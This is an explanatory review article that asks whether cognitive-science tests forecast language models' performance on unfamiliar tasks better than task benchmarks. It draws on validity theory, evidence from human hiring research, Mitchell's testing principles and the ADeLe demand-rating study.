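# Do cognitive-science tests predict how AI models behave in new situations better than task benchmarks?

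## The question and how it can be tested

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that carry out longer tasks on a computer. Developers, buyers and regulators judge them mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Each model gets a score, such as the percentage of problems it answers correctly. The score measures how the model did on those problems, but most people who read it want to know how the model will do on work that nobody has yet tried it on. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children, and hardly care about a mathematics benchmark as such.

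Kearns lists reasons why a model's test score is weak evidence of how it will do on new work. The model's training data may have included the test problems or close copies of them (researchers call this contamination), so the model may reproduce the answers from memory. The answer key may contain mistakes. And rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, can change a model's score a lot even though the underlying problem is the same.

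Psychologists faced a related problem with human tests and dealt with it by asking what ability or disposition lies behind a score. Some AI researchers now do the same for language models, using tests of causal reasoning, memory and even personality. They hope that a well-measured ability will predict how a model handles unfamiliar material more accurately than a benchmark percentage does. Few studies have compared the two kinds of test on the same models and the same outcomes.

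### Two kinds of test

A task benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which a model gets an aggregate score. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, is typical. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a test intended to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, in which models give short answers to word problems and get credit for exactly matching the right answer. For example, a problem of this type might ask how many rolls a baker sells in all if she sells 48 on Monday and half as many on Tuesday, and a model would get credit for answering 72.

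A cognitive test starts with a named ability or disposition from psychology or cognitive science, and its designers look for items that elicit it. The best-known example is the Sally-Anne story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, which requires distinguishing what Sally believes from what is true. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the story as an example of an item that may require a good deal of reasoning about other minds but none about quantities. One right answer proves little, because the story is famous and surely in a model's training data. A careful tester therefore adds variants, such as one in which Sally watches Anne move the marble. The right answer is then the box, so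 a model that still answers "basket" has learned the story without learning to reason about beliefs.

Cognitive tests and task benchmarks overlap. GSM8K is a task benchmark, but its makers described its problems as a way to probe informal reasoning, which is an ability. A collection of several hundred stories that test reasoning about beliefs, scored with one overall percentage, has the format of a benchmark, and Bean and colleagues count one such collection among the benchmarks they review. Some cognitive methods involve no new test questions. ADeLe, the method of Zhou and colleagues, takes questions from existing benchmarks and rates how much of each ability a question requires (its demand levels), then estimates the model's level on each ability (its ability profile).

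The same question can appear in both kinds of test, and much of the difference is in how the tester uses the answers. An average score depends on the mix of problems as well as on the model. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones. It scores 60% on an even mix, but 42% on a set with four hard problems to every easy one. A tester who knows the two separate rates, and can tell easy problems from hard ones in advance, can predict both scores, but one who knows only the 60% average can't. The value of cognitive tests depends on whether they provide that extra information for material that is really unfamiliar.

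### Measuring an ability and forecasting an outcome

The terms for this question come from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety or the ability to plan experiments, that nobody observes directly but that the tester assumes is reflected in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers claim it measures. Predictive validity is how well test scores forecast a separate outcome measured later. In their example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but may care a great deal about what the block test predicts.

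Their invented example shows why claiming that a test measures a construct takes more evidence than using the test to make a prediction. Test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) The tester can use this correlation to predict sweating without knowing what X measures. But if the tester says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can answer that it may measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' money should give a different result. The tester then needs further evidence. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, and together these results make anxiety the better interpretation.

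Cronbach and Meehl's reason for going to this trouble, even when the aim is only to forecast, is the main argument for cognitive tests of AI. They write that a counselor often has to forecast behavior in situations for which nobody has measured the correlation with X. A table of past correlations doesn't help there, but the counselor can use accumulated knowledge about anxiety in general. Some psychologists disagreed at the time. Anne Anastasi called it pure speculation to claim that a test measures anything beyond the outcome it predicts, and others proposed just listing how strongly each test predicts each outcome of interest. Cronbach and Meehl replied that an old test's record can substitute for a new test's only when the two correlate so highly that neither reliably measures anything the other doesn't.

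The case for simply recording which tests predict which results is stronger for language models than for people, because a researcher can run dozens of models on hundreds of tasks. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) did this with 65 models and 163 tasks in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They distinguish evaluating a model for one job, such as fixing software bugs, from evaluating abilities that should matter across many jobs, including ones that don't exist yet. They argue that evaluations of general abilities should be judged by how well they predict performance on unseen tasks. This standard applies equally to benchmarks and cognitive tests, whatever their makers say they measure.

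Good forecasts do not show what a test measures, though. Kearns finds that when researchers apply the standard statistical methods of psychology to benchmark scores, the "capabilities" they extract are often stand-ins for model size. A test labeled "reasoning" could forecast well merely because larger models do better at nearly everything. It would have predictive validity, but this would not be evidence that it measured reasoning, and its forecasts might be wrong for a small model that reasons unusually well. Conversely, a test can measure memory well and still not predict performance on a task that models fail because they lack knowledge.

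The review by Bean and colleagues shows how rarely the makers of AI tests have examined such matters. It began with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published no later than 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then removed off-topic papers, leaving 522. Its decisions agreed well with human ones on a sample of 50 papers. Twenty-nine experts read these 522 papers, each in their own area, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

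Of the 445 papers, 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark had construct validity. That count is generous because it includes papers that argued their design captured users' intentions better but didn't test this. Most papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of papers. Only 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, which comes closest to a check on prediction. The coding was far from exact, with agreement averaging 0.52 on 46 papers that two people reviewed, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review.

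These findings don't count against task benchmarks in particular, because the 445 papers also include tests of theory of mind and psychological values, which the review does not score separately. A test named after a psychological concept still needs evidence that it measures that concept.

### What counts as new

Forecasts get harder as the material becomes less like the data they are based on. Material is called out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data used to train the model or to fit the predictor. The term covers very different distances from that data, and it helps to distinguish four.

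The smallest change in situation is a new problem of a familiar type, and a benchmark score can fail to predict performance even there. Bean and colleagues note that models did markedly worse on a new set of problems written to resemble GSM8K, probably because the original had leaked into training data. They also cite AIME, an American mathematics competition that contestants take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so success on it does not predict success on the same kinds of problems with large numbers.

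With new tasks, the type of problem changes too, as when someone uses results on algebra and law questions to forecast results on questions about chemical reactions. A new benchmark may differ from the old ones in question format, difficulty and grading all at once. Zhou and colleagues test their forecasts at all three levels by holding back single questions, then entire tasks, then entire benchmarks.

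Real use differs most from test conditions. There is no answer key for a patient's case or an office's email backlog, people react to what the model writes, and requests may be unclear. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. Success at predicting one benchmark's results from another's is therefore only indirect evidence that benchmark results can predict how a model will behave in a hospital.

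It also matters whether the material is new to the predictor, the language models, or both. Zhou and colleagues hide a benchmark from the predictor, but its questions are public, and the language models may have seen some of them in training. Krumdick and colleagues hide the results of ten models on a group of tasks, but their method already has the results of 55 other models on those same tasks, which show which problems are hard. This setup is realistic for someone who wants to estimate how a newly released model will do on existing benchmarks, but it is easier than forecasting results on a task that no model has tried.

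### Which problems, or which models

Predicting performance can mean two things. Item-level prediction means forecasting which individual problems a given model will get right. A hospital needs this to know when to send a case to a human. A company choosing between two suppliers needs model-level prediction, which means forecasting how well different models will score on a new task.

A benchmark average is useless for predicting which problems a model will solve. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on AIME, but Zhou and colleagues observe that this number doesn't distinguish an easy AIME problem from a very hard one, so it gives the same forecast for both. The average may work quite well for choosing between models, since a model that beats another on many old tasks will often beat it on a new one. Zhou and colleagues concede that averages extrapolate "to an extent" for selecting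 a system. Krumdick and colleagues, using a statistical model of abilities fitted to ordinary benchmark answers, needed a new model's answers to only 16 well-chosen problems to forecast its scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points.

A plain average makes the same prediction for every question, so it cannot pick out individual failures. Beating it at this task is therefore little evidence for a cognitive method. For a fair test, the method should be compared with another predictor that also looks at each question, such as a program trained on the wording of benchmark questions and the model's record on them. Zhou and colleagues include predictors of this kind.

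Researchers grade item-level forecasts with three main measures.

- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure. As *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) notes, chance is 0.5 and the measure ignores whether the stated probabilities are accurate; only their order counts.
- Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates. To compute it, one sorts the problems into groups with similar forecasts and compares each group's average forecast with the share the model solved.
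- Mean squared error, which forecasters also call the Brier score, is the average of the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It punishes both bad ordering and bad calibration, and lower is better.

Some invented numbers show how these come apart.

| Forecast | What happens | AUROC | Calibration error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
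| 70% for every problem | The model solves 70% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for the easier half, 50% for the harder half | The model solves 90% and 50% | 0.74 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 70% for every problem of a new benchmark | The model solves 40% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The top row shows the benchmark average used as a forecast on the same benchmark. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison of a success with a failure is a tie, which counts as half. On a new benchmark (bottom row), the average loses its calibration too. A low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence of skill. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for such predictors, includes a rescaled squared error that is 0 for a predictor that always forecasts the model's average, 1 for a perfect predictor and negative for one that does worse than the average.

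Model-level forecasts need other measures, usually the correlation between predicted and actual scores across models and the average error in percentage points. The number of models limits the precision of both. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, even if the models are assumed to be independent. They rarely are, since many belong to the same few families.

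### What a second test adds

A cognitive test that correlates well with performance on a new task may still not improve a prediction made from benchmark scores. In *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, Hunsley and Meyer (2003) say a measure has incremental validity if it adds to the prediction of an outcome beyond what other sources of data already predict. Whether a cognitive test does so depends on how strongly the test and the benchmark scores each correlate with performance on the new task, and how strongly they correlate with each other.

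Take a general index, meaning one number per model that summarizes many benchmark scores. It is a strong opponent, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. Suppose that across a group of models the index correlates 0.80 with scores on a new task, and a cognitive test correlates 0.60 with them. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variance that a predictor explains, that is, how much of the spread in the models' scores it accounts for. The index explains 64% and the test 36%. These shares do not simply add up, as the two predictors overlap. Write *a* for the test's correlation with the task, *b* for the index's, and *c* for the correlation between test and index. The part of the test that is independent of the index correlates with the task at

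(*a* − *b* × *c*) / √(1 − *c*²),

and the square of this is the share of variance that the test adds.

If the test and the index correlate 0.75 with each other, the numerator is 0.60 − 0.80 × 0.75 = 0. Together they explain 64% of the variance in performance on the new task, the same as the index alone, because the test's 0.60 correlation with the new task comes entirely from what it shares with the index. If the two correlate only 0.40, the numerator is 0.60 − 0.32 = 0.28, the whole expression is about 0.31, and the test adds roughly 9 percentage points, for a total of about 73%. The test alone predicts performance on the new task equally well in both cases, so a study that reports only the 0.60 cannot distinguish them.

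Hunsley and Meyer explain that the usual procedure assigns all shared variance to whichever measure the analyst enters first. In the example with the 0.75 overlap, an analyst who started with the cognitive test would attribute 36% of the variance to it and a further 28 points to the index. The arithmetic is correct in either order, but people already have benchmark scores for almost every model. The practical question is therefore what a cognitive test adds to those scores, which means entering the index first.

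It is harder to say how much a predictor must add to be worth including. As a rough guide, Hunsley and Meyer suggest that the third predictor in a series makes a reasonable contribution if the expression above equals 0.15 to 0.20, which is only 2 to 4% of the variance. Item-level studies can measure added value in another way. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which examines models' assessments of their own chances of success, reports how much the statistical fit improves when another kind of self-assessment is added to a chosen baseline.

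An apparent gain can also be spurious. Adding a second test may improve predictions only because that test is more reliable, for example because it has more items. This helps a user who only wants better forecasts, but it does not show that the test measures an additional ability. An error that affects both the predictor and the outcome is a worse problem. Suppose a cognitive test and the new task are both multiple-choice, and some models tend to choose the first option. This tendency lowers both scores and raises the correlation between them, but the resulting gain will disappear on tasks without answer options.

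The psychologist Lee Sechrest, who introduced the idea of incremental validity in 1963, held that a test for practical use must improve on the information people collect anyway and on simpler, cheaper tests. According to Hunsley and Meyer, psychologists who study employee selection have taken this requirement most seriously, because their outcomes are clear and every mistake costs employers money.

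## Ability tests and work samples in human hiring

Employers have long faced a similar choice. To assess a would-be bookkeeper, a firm can give a general reasoning test or hand over a month of receipts and ask for a set of accounts. Psychologists have studied such methods since the first decade of the 20th century, usually by comparing test scores with supervisors' ratings of the same people's work. Like model-level prediction in AI, this approach helps an employer choose between applicants but doesn't identify the tasks at which a particular worker will fail.

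### Signs and samples

The reasoning test is a sign, meaning that it measures a construct, such as intelligence, that theory links to the job. The bookkeeping exercise is a sample of the behavior the employer wants. Wernimont and Campbell drew this distinction for hiring in 1968, and *Predicting Performance in Higher Education Using Proximal Predictors* credits them with arguing that samples predict better than signs. The idea is that people behave consistently, so their present performance on a very similar task is the best guide to their future performance.

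Work samples still depend on abilities. Doing the accounts well takes numeracy, care and patience, and *Admission testing for higher education* notes that researchers often assume a sample draws on the same mix of traits as the job itself. The tester doesn't have to know what the mix is, so critics object that such a test lacks construct validity. *A trial studying approach to predict college achievement*, which defends the use of work samples in university admissions, replies that testers do not need traits when they can reliably sample the behavior they care about. Testers do need to know what the person will have to do, and the paper considers the approach especially suitable for specific programs, such as law or medicine.

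Cognitive tests of AI models are signs. A task benchmark is a sample only if its tasks resemble the work the user wants to predict. A set of software bugs is a good sample for a company that wants bugs fixed. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, which almost no one solves as part of a job, so anyone who takes a high score as evidence of general reasoning is using it as a sign. Benchmarks made from the tasks of particular occupations come closer to work samples. The evidence for samples in human hiring therefore supports benchmarks that resemble the intended work, but gives little support to other benchmarks.

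### How well each method predicts job performance

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarized 85 years of research and provided the standard validity figures for hiring methods for two decades. A method's validity is its average correlation with job performance after statistical corrections. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reworked the figures and lowered most of them.

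| Method | Schmidt and Hunter's estimate | Sackett and colleagues' estimate | Uncorrected correlation in the studies Sackett and colleagues used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (planned questions and scoring) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.28 and 0.36 in two reviews |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The main dispute is about range restriction. A study can measure job performance only for people who have the job. If a firm hires the half of its applicants with the highest test scores, the standard deviation of scores among its workers is 60% of that among applicants. The test then correlates less with performance than it would if the firm had hired everyone. A standard formula corrects for this, but it can be used only when both standard deviations are known.

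Researchers usually know the spread of test scores among both applicants and hires only in predictive studies, which test applicants and follow up those who get the job. About 80% of hiring studies are concurrent, meaning that they test current workers. Earlier reviewers often took the correction for narrowed spread from the predictive studies and applied it to all of them. Sackett and colleagues show that this correction is too large for concurrent studies, because the firm chose its current workers by some other method, such as an interview, which narrows the range of test scores only slightly. Even if that method correlates 0.50 with the test, about the highest figure they found between different methods, the spread among workers is at least 90% of the spread among applicants unless the firm hires fewer than about one applicant in ten.

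This argument lowered the estimate for ability tests the most. Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 came from studies of a United States government test battery, which found an average correlation of 0.28 between test scores and supervisors' ratings in jobs of medium complexity. Correcting for noise in the ratings raised the figure to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it another 42%, to 0.51. The original analysis had no applicant scores for the second correction, so it used the spread of scores among workers pooled from many different jobs. Sackett and colleagues calculate that a correction this large is possible only if employers had chosen their workers by a method that correlated at least 0.80 with the test, which they consider implausible. They dropped the correction, added other studies and arrived at 0.31.

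The figure for work samples fell slightly further because Sackett and colleagues replaced an old review with a newer one of 54 studies, which found weaker correlations. Range restriction was not a factor. Schmidt and Hunter state in their notes that they could not correct the work-sample figure for it, and the same is true of job-knowledge tests. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues removed a correction that had added 38%, but also included a second review with higher correlations.

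Some researchers dispute the revision. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the advice against correcting concurrent studies, and Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, argue for continued use of ability tests. Critics also object to averaging over all jobs, and the older figures support this objection. Schmidt and Hunter reported 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for unskilled ones. There seems to be less room for disagreement about range restriction, because Sackett and colleagues calculate that even correcting for extreme selection by a plausible earlier method would bring the ability figure to no more than 0.34.

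Newer studies give even lower estimates. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. *Intelligence tests are a weaker predictor of job performance than long believed* (Dolan, October 2026) describes a larger synthesis, published in the *Journal of Business and Psychology*, of more than 200 recent samples with over 109,000 workers. That synthesis put the validity of ability tests at less than half the textbook figure of 0.51, or below about 0.26, which is consistent with the corrected 0.22.

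Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, conclude that the evidence favors samples over signs. Their four best methods are all specific to the job: structured interviews, job-knowledge tests, life-history questionnaires scored by what has predicted performance before, and work samples. Personality questionnaires show the same pattern. Emotional stability has an estimated validity of 0.09 when the questions are general and 0.23 when they concern behavior at work. (The theory of planned behavior, which links people's intentions to their actions, makes a similar case for asking about the specific behavior.)

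Work samples' lead over ability tests is less impressive. It was 0.02 in the 2022 figures and grew only with the newer data on ability tests. The two averages also come from different studies of different jobs, and results vary widely between settings. The estimates imply that validity is below 0.21 for work samples in about one setting in ten, and below 0.13 for ability tests in about one in ten.

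An employer can use both a work sample and an ability test. On Schmidt and Hunter's figures, a work sample alone explains 29% of the variance in job performance, and adding an ability test raises the total to 40%. On the 2022 figures, the ability test adds less, raising the total from 11% to 15%, assuming the two tests still correlate at 0.38, as Schmidt and Hunter report.

### From workers to models

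Hiring research offers little evidence about work unlike any the worker or model has done before, which is where cognitive tests of AI should be most useful. Employers can give work samples only to people who already know the job. For beginners, Schmidt and Hunter recommended ability tests because they were the best available predictor of how well people learn a job. The revised figures are for job performance, so they do not establish how well ability tests predict learning. But they weaken the assumption that a general ability must be a strong predictor just because it is general.

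The choice of outcome also matters. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, examined how well ability tests predict supervisors' ratings, production records, instructors' ratings, grades and work samples. The work sample is an outcome here, much as a benchmark score is when AI researchers use a cognitive test to predict it. A benchmark score is only indirect evidence about actual use.

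Range restriction affects AI studies too. Researchers often calculate correlations across models ranging from tiny ones to the best available, whereas a buyer usually chooses among a few strong models with similar scores. Suppose a general index correlates 0.80 with performance on a new task across all models, and the spread of index scores among the buyer's candidates is 40% of the full spread. The formula that Sackett and colleagues use then gives a correlation of only 0.47 among the candidates. This assumes the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter for weak and strong models. A cognitive test loses predictive power in the same way if the candidates have similar scores on it.

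A more basic difficulty is that every test-taker in the hiring studies was human. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and abstraction, discussed this in a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 and in the essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Mitchell argues that tests made for people rely on assumptions about the test-taker that may be false for a model. For example, someone who passes a medical licensing exam can't have memorized every question ever published, so passing is reasonable evidence of medical understanding. A model may have seen the questions in training, pieced together an answer from many similar ones, or used a shortcut, meaning a feature of the questions that happens to go with the right answer. Its passing score can therefore be poor evidence of the same understanding.

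### Lessons from babies and animals

Mitchell proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study infants and animals, since those researchers can't assume that their subjects think like human adults. One of the essay's six principles is to distrust one's own tendency to see human qualities everywhere. For example, a monkey that seems to be smiling happily is terrified.

Another approach is to look for different strategies that could produce the same behavior and design experiments to rule them out. The classic case is Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his answers. An official investigation in 1904 judged the ability genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

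Research on infants shows how long this process can take. In a 2007 study, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and almost all then reached for the helper. Other researchers noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the babies chose each puppet about half the time. The original study's lead researcher ran new experiments that questioned the bouncing result, but in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

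Mitchell also recommends varying the test items. In one of Mitchell's studies, GPT-3 and later GPT models solved letter puzzles (if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to?) but did much worse when the puzzles used a reordered alphabet. People did about equally well with both alphabets.

Two further principles are to ask how the test-taker reached its answers and to distinguish its ability from its test performance. Both apply to Mitchell's work on grid puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and must infer the rule that turns one into the other. When OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models produced the right grid from a text version of the puzzle, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. A score based on correct grids alone overstated how often the models had grasped the idea. With images, such a score could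 instead understate it, because models sometimes stated the right rule but produced a wrong grid after misjudging its dimensions. Mitchell's last principle is to study failures and publish negative results.

These experiments are good evidence about what the tests measured, but weaker evidence for Mitchell's broader claim that benchmark scores rarely predict real-world capability, because they do not compare the scores with outcomes in actual use. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026, so these failures may have disappeared.

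The argument about human assumptions applies to benchmarks too. Mitchell agrees, and lists memorized questions and shortcuts among the reasons to distrust benchmark scores. Even problems taken from real jobs can leak into training data. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer benchmarks to cognitive tests, but it does support using new items and control conditions in both.

Work samples do have one advantage here, because a shortcut does no harm if it also works on the job. Hans would have done well in a job where the questioner always knew the answer and stood in view. An employer who tested him under those conditions would have predicted his performance correctly without understanding how he got his answers. The prediction would have failed once a questioner didn't know the answer, and only an experiment like Pfungst's could have warned the employer in advance.

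## Rating the demands of each question: the ADeLe study

ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels") rates a question's demands and a model's abilities on the same scales, so a tester can compare the demands of a question the model hasn't seen with the model's past performance. Zhou and colleagues released the study as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. They forecast how models would perform on individual benchmark questions, but did not study the models in actual use.

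### Nineteen ratings per question

Each question gets a demand level on 18 scales. Eleven describe cognitive abilities, among them attention, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and working out what other people think. Five describe knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two cover things that make a question harder without calling for more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet, where a model might have learned the answer. Volume reflects how long the question takes a competent person. For example, ten easy additions need no more arithmetical skill than one, but if the answer counts as correct only when all ten are right, there are ten chances to make a mistake. A separate rating, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess will fail, which is 75 for a multiple-choice question with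 four options.

A written rubric defines each scale's levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with three sample questions per level. To make each level about equally demanding across scales, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb: roughly one person in 10 should be able to answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. On the knowledge scales, this corresponds to the steps from elementary school to graduate study. The levels rest on judgment, though, and nobody checked them by giving the questions to large samples of people. The preprint suggests that the Sally-Anne story may be level 4 for understanding other minds, which would mean that about one person in 1,000 gets it right, but most schoolchildren do.

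Rating 16,108 questions on 18 scales takes 289,944 judgments, so the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, do the rating. For each judgment, it read a question and one scale's rubric, reasoned step by step and gave a level. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question, and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. On the agreement index they used, 1 means complete agreement, 0 means the agreement expected from random ratings, and 0.7 usually counts as good. GPT-4o's agreement with the settled ratings averaged 0.86, compared with 0.83 among the human raters before discussion.

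GPT-4o was one of the models whose answers the study forecast, so its ratings might simply reflect which questions are hard for GPT-4o. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, and the forecasts were almost as good (AUROC fell by less than 0.01). With a much smaller rater, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.05. The method therefore needs a capable rater, but that rater doesn't have to be GPT-4o.

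### The questions and the models

The questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on subjects including mathematics, chemistry, medical calculations, law and reasoning about time. Zhou and colleagues looked for benchmarks on which models of GPT-4's level scored below 75%, and they left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones. They then removed the questions that GPT-4o rated worst for clarity, objectivity or accuracy of the answer key. They also dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because two grading models gave conflicting or uncertain grades to GPT-4o's answers. This filtering removed noise, but it also makes forecasting easier than it would be in ordinary use.

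Fifteen language models answered the questions: six from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama family and four smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Their success rates ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, an old model, to 84% for OpenAI's o1. Six of the 15 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. All 15 are much less capable than the models of late 2026.

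Researchers can use the ratings to check what a benchmark measures before any model answers it. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to test logical reasoning. According to the ratings, it also places considerable demands on knowledge and nearly all the other abilities, so a low score doesn't show that a model reasons badly. In several benchmarks on reasoning about time, nearly all the questions have similar levels of demand, which makes them poor at separating models that are fairly good at such reasoning from those that are very good.

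### From ratings to an ability profile

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that are at least as demanding on that scale as on any other. They calculate the share that the model solves at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to these shares. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, though in practice they use the area under the curve, which is nearly the same number. A model with an ability of 4 therefore has an even chance of solving a level 4 question and a better chance of solving an easier one. They also assume that success would fall to zero at an imaginary level 20, and some models have abilities above 5.

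The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, has a natural-science ability of 4.3, estimated from 3,786 questions, of which it solved 62%. If a tester made 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5, the model's average score would drop below 40%. Its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not have changed. The ability estimate therefore doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions, as an average does, but it still depends partly on which questions are used. Few questions place only one demand on a model, and according to the supplement, the curves depend on which demands tend to occur together in the chosen benchmarks.

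The profiles show some plausible patterns. Knowledge depends mostly on model size, while reasoning models do better on logic, quantities and picking out relevant information. Reasoning models also seem to do better at understanding other minds, but that result is based on only about 300 questions.

Zhou and colleagues give an example of how a profile can explain a failure. A model with four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) faces a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that the model will fail because its second ability is two levels too low. A stronger second ability or a question that demands less of it would help, but a stronger third ability would not.

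The prediction assumes that the weakest ability decides the outcome. The supplement tests less strict assumptions with a formula that needs no training. The formula calculates a chance of success for each ability *a* and demand *d*, 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)), and averages these chances. If we ignore guessing, it gives the following results for the example.

| | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Fourth ability |
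|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| Chance of success on this demand alone | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

If the weakest ability decides, the model has a 12% chance of success. The ordinary mean of the four is 67%, and the geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, is 52%. The version of the formula that ranked the real questions best, with an AUROC of 0.76 across the 15 models, lies between these two means. It gives 57%, so it would not predict failure. That is only a rough estimate, because the formula's probabilities were off by 0.11 on average. But the results suggest that strengths partly make up for weaknesses, or that the 18 scales do not separate abilities as cleanly as the example does.

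### Forecasting which questions a model gets right

The main forecasts do better than this, but they do not use the ability profile. For each language model, Zhou and colleagues train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees that sort questions by their ratings. They train it on the 19 ratings of each training question and whether the model got it right. The forest's success is evidence that the demand ratings are informative, but only indirect evidence that the 18 ability estimates are correct.

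They compared the forest with two predictors that work from the wording of the question. One is another random forest, whose input is the average of the question's word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings). The other is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they fine-tuned to predict success directly from the text. The preprint gives these averages, weighted toward more accurate models.

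| What is new to the predictor | Measure | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Whole tasks | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| Whole benchmarks | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| | Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

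The supplement to the *Nature* version repeats the results for demand ratings with differences of at most 0.002.

On familiar tasks, the forest trained on the ratings ranks questions no better than the fine-tuned Llama does, though its probabilities are more accurate. Once GPT-4o has rated the questions, training the forest takes four seconds per model on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning the Llama predictor took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. The forest becomes the better predictor as the material becomes less familiar. A level 4 demand on logic is meant to be the same in every benchmark, whereas wording that goes with success in one may not predict success in another.

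The word embeddings did worse than chance on new benchmarks, with an AUROC as low as 0.39 for the largest Llama model. This can happen when researchers pool forecasts from several left-out benchmarks. Leaving out an easy benchmark lowers the success rate in the remaining training data, and leaving out a hard one raises it. A predictor that relies mostly on that rate will forecast low success on the easy benchmark and high success on the hard one. On new benchmarks, the lead of 0.05 to 0.06 over the fine-tuned Llama is therefore more informative than the lead of 0.27 over the embeddings.

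The supplement tests a simpler baseline that is harder to beat. GPT-4o rates each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and a random forest uses only that rating to predict whether a model will answer correctly. This method reaches an average AUROC of 0.70 on new benchmarks, about the same as the fine-tuned Llama. In one study that Zhou and colleagues cite, people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance.

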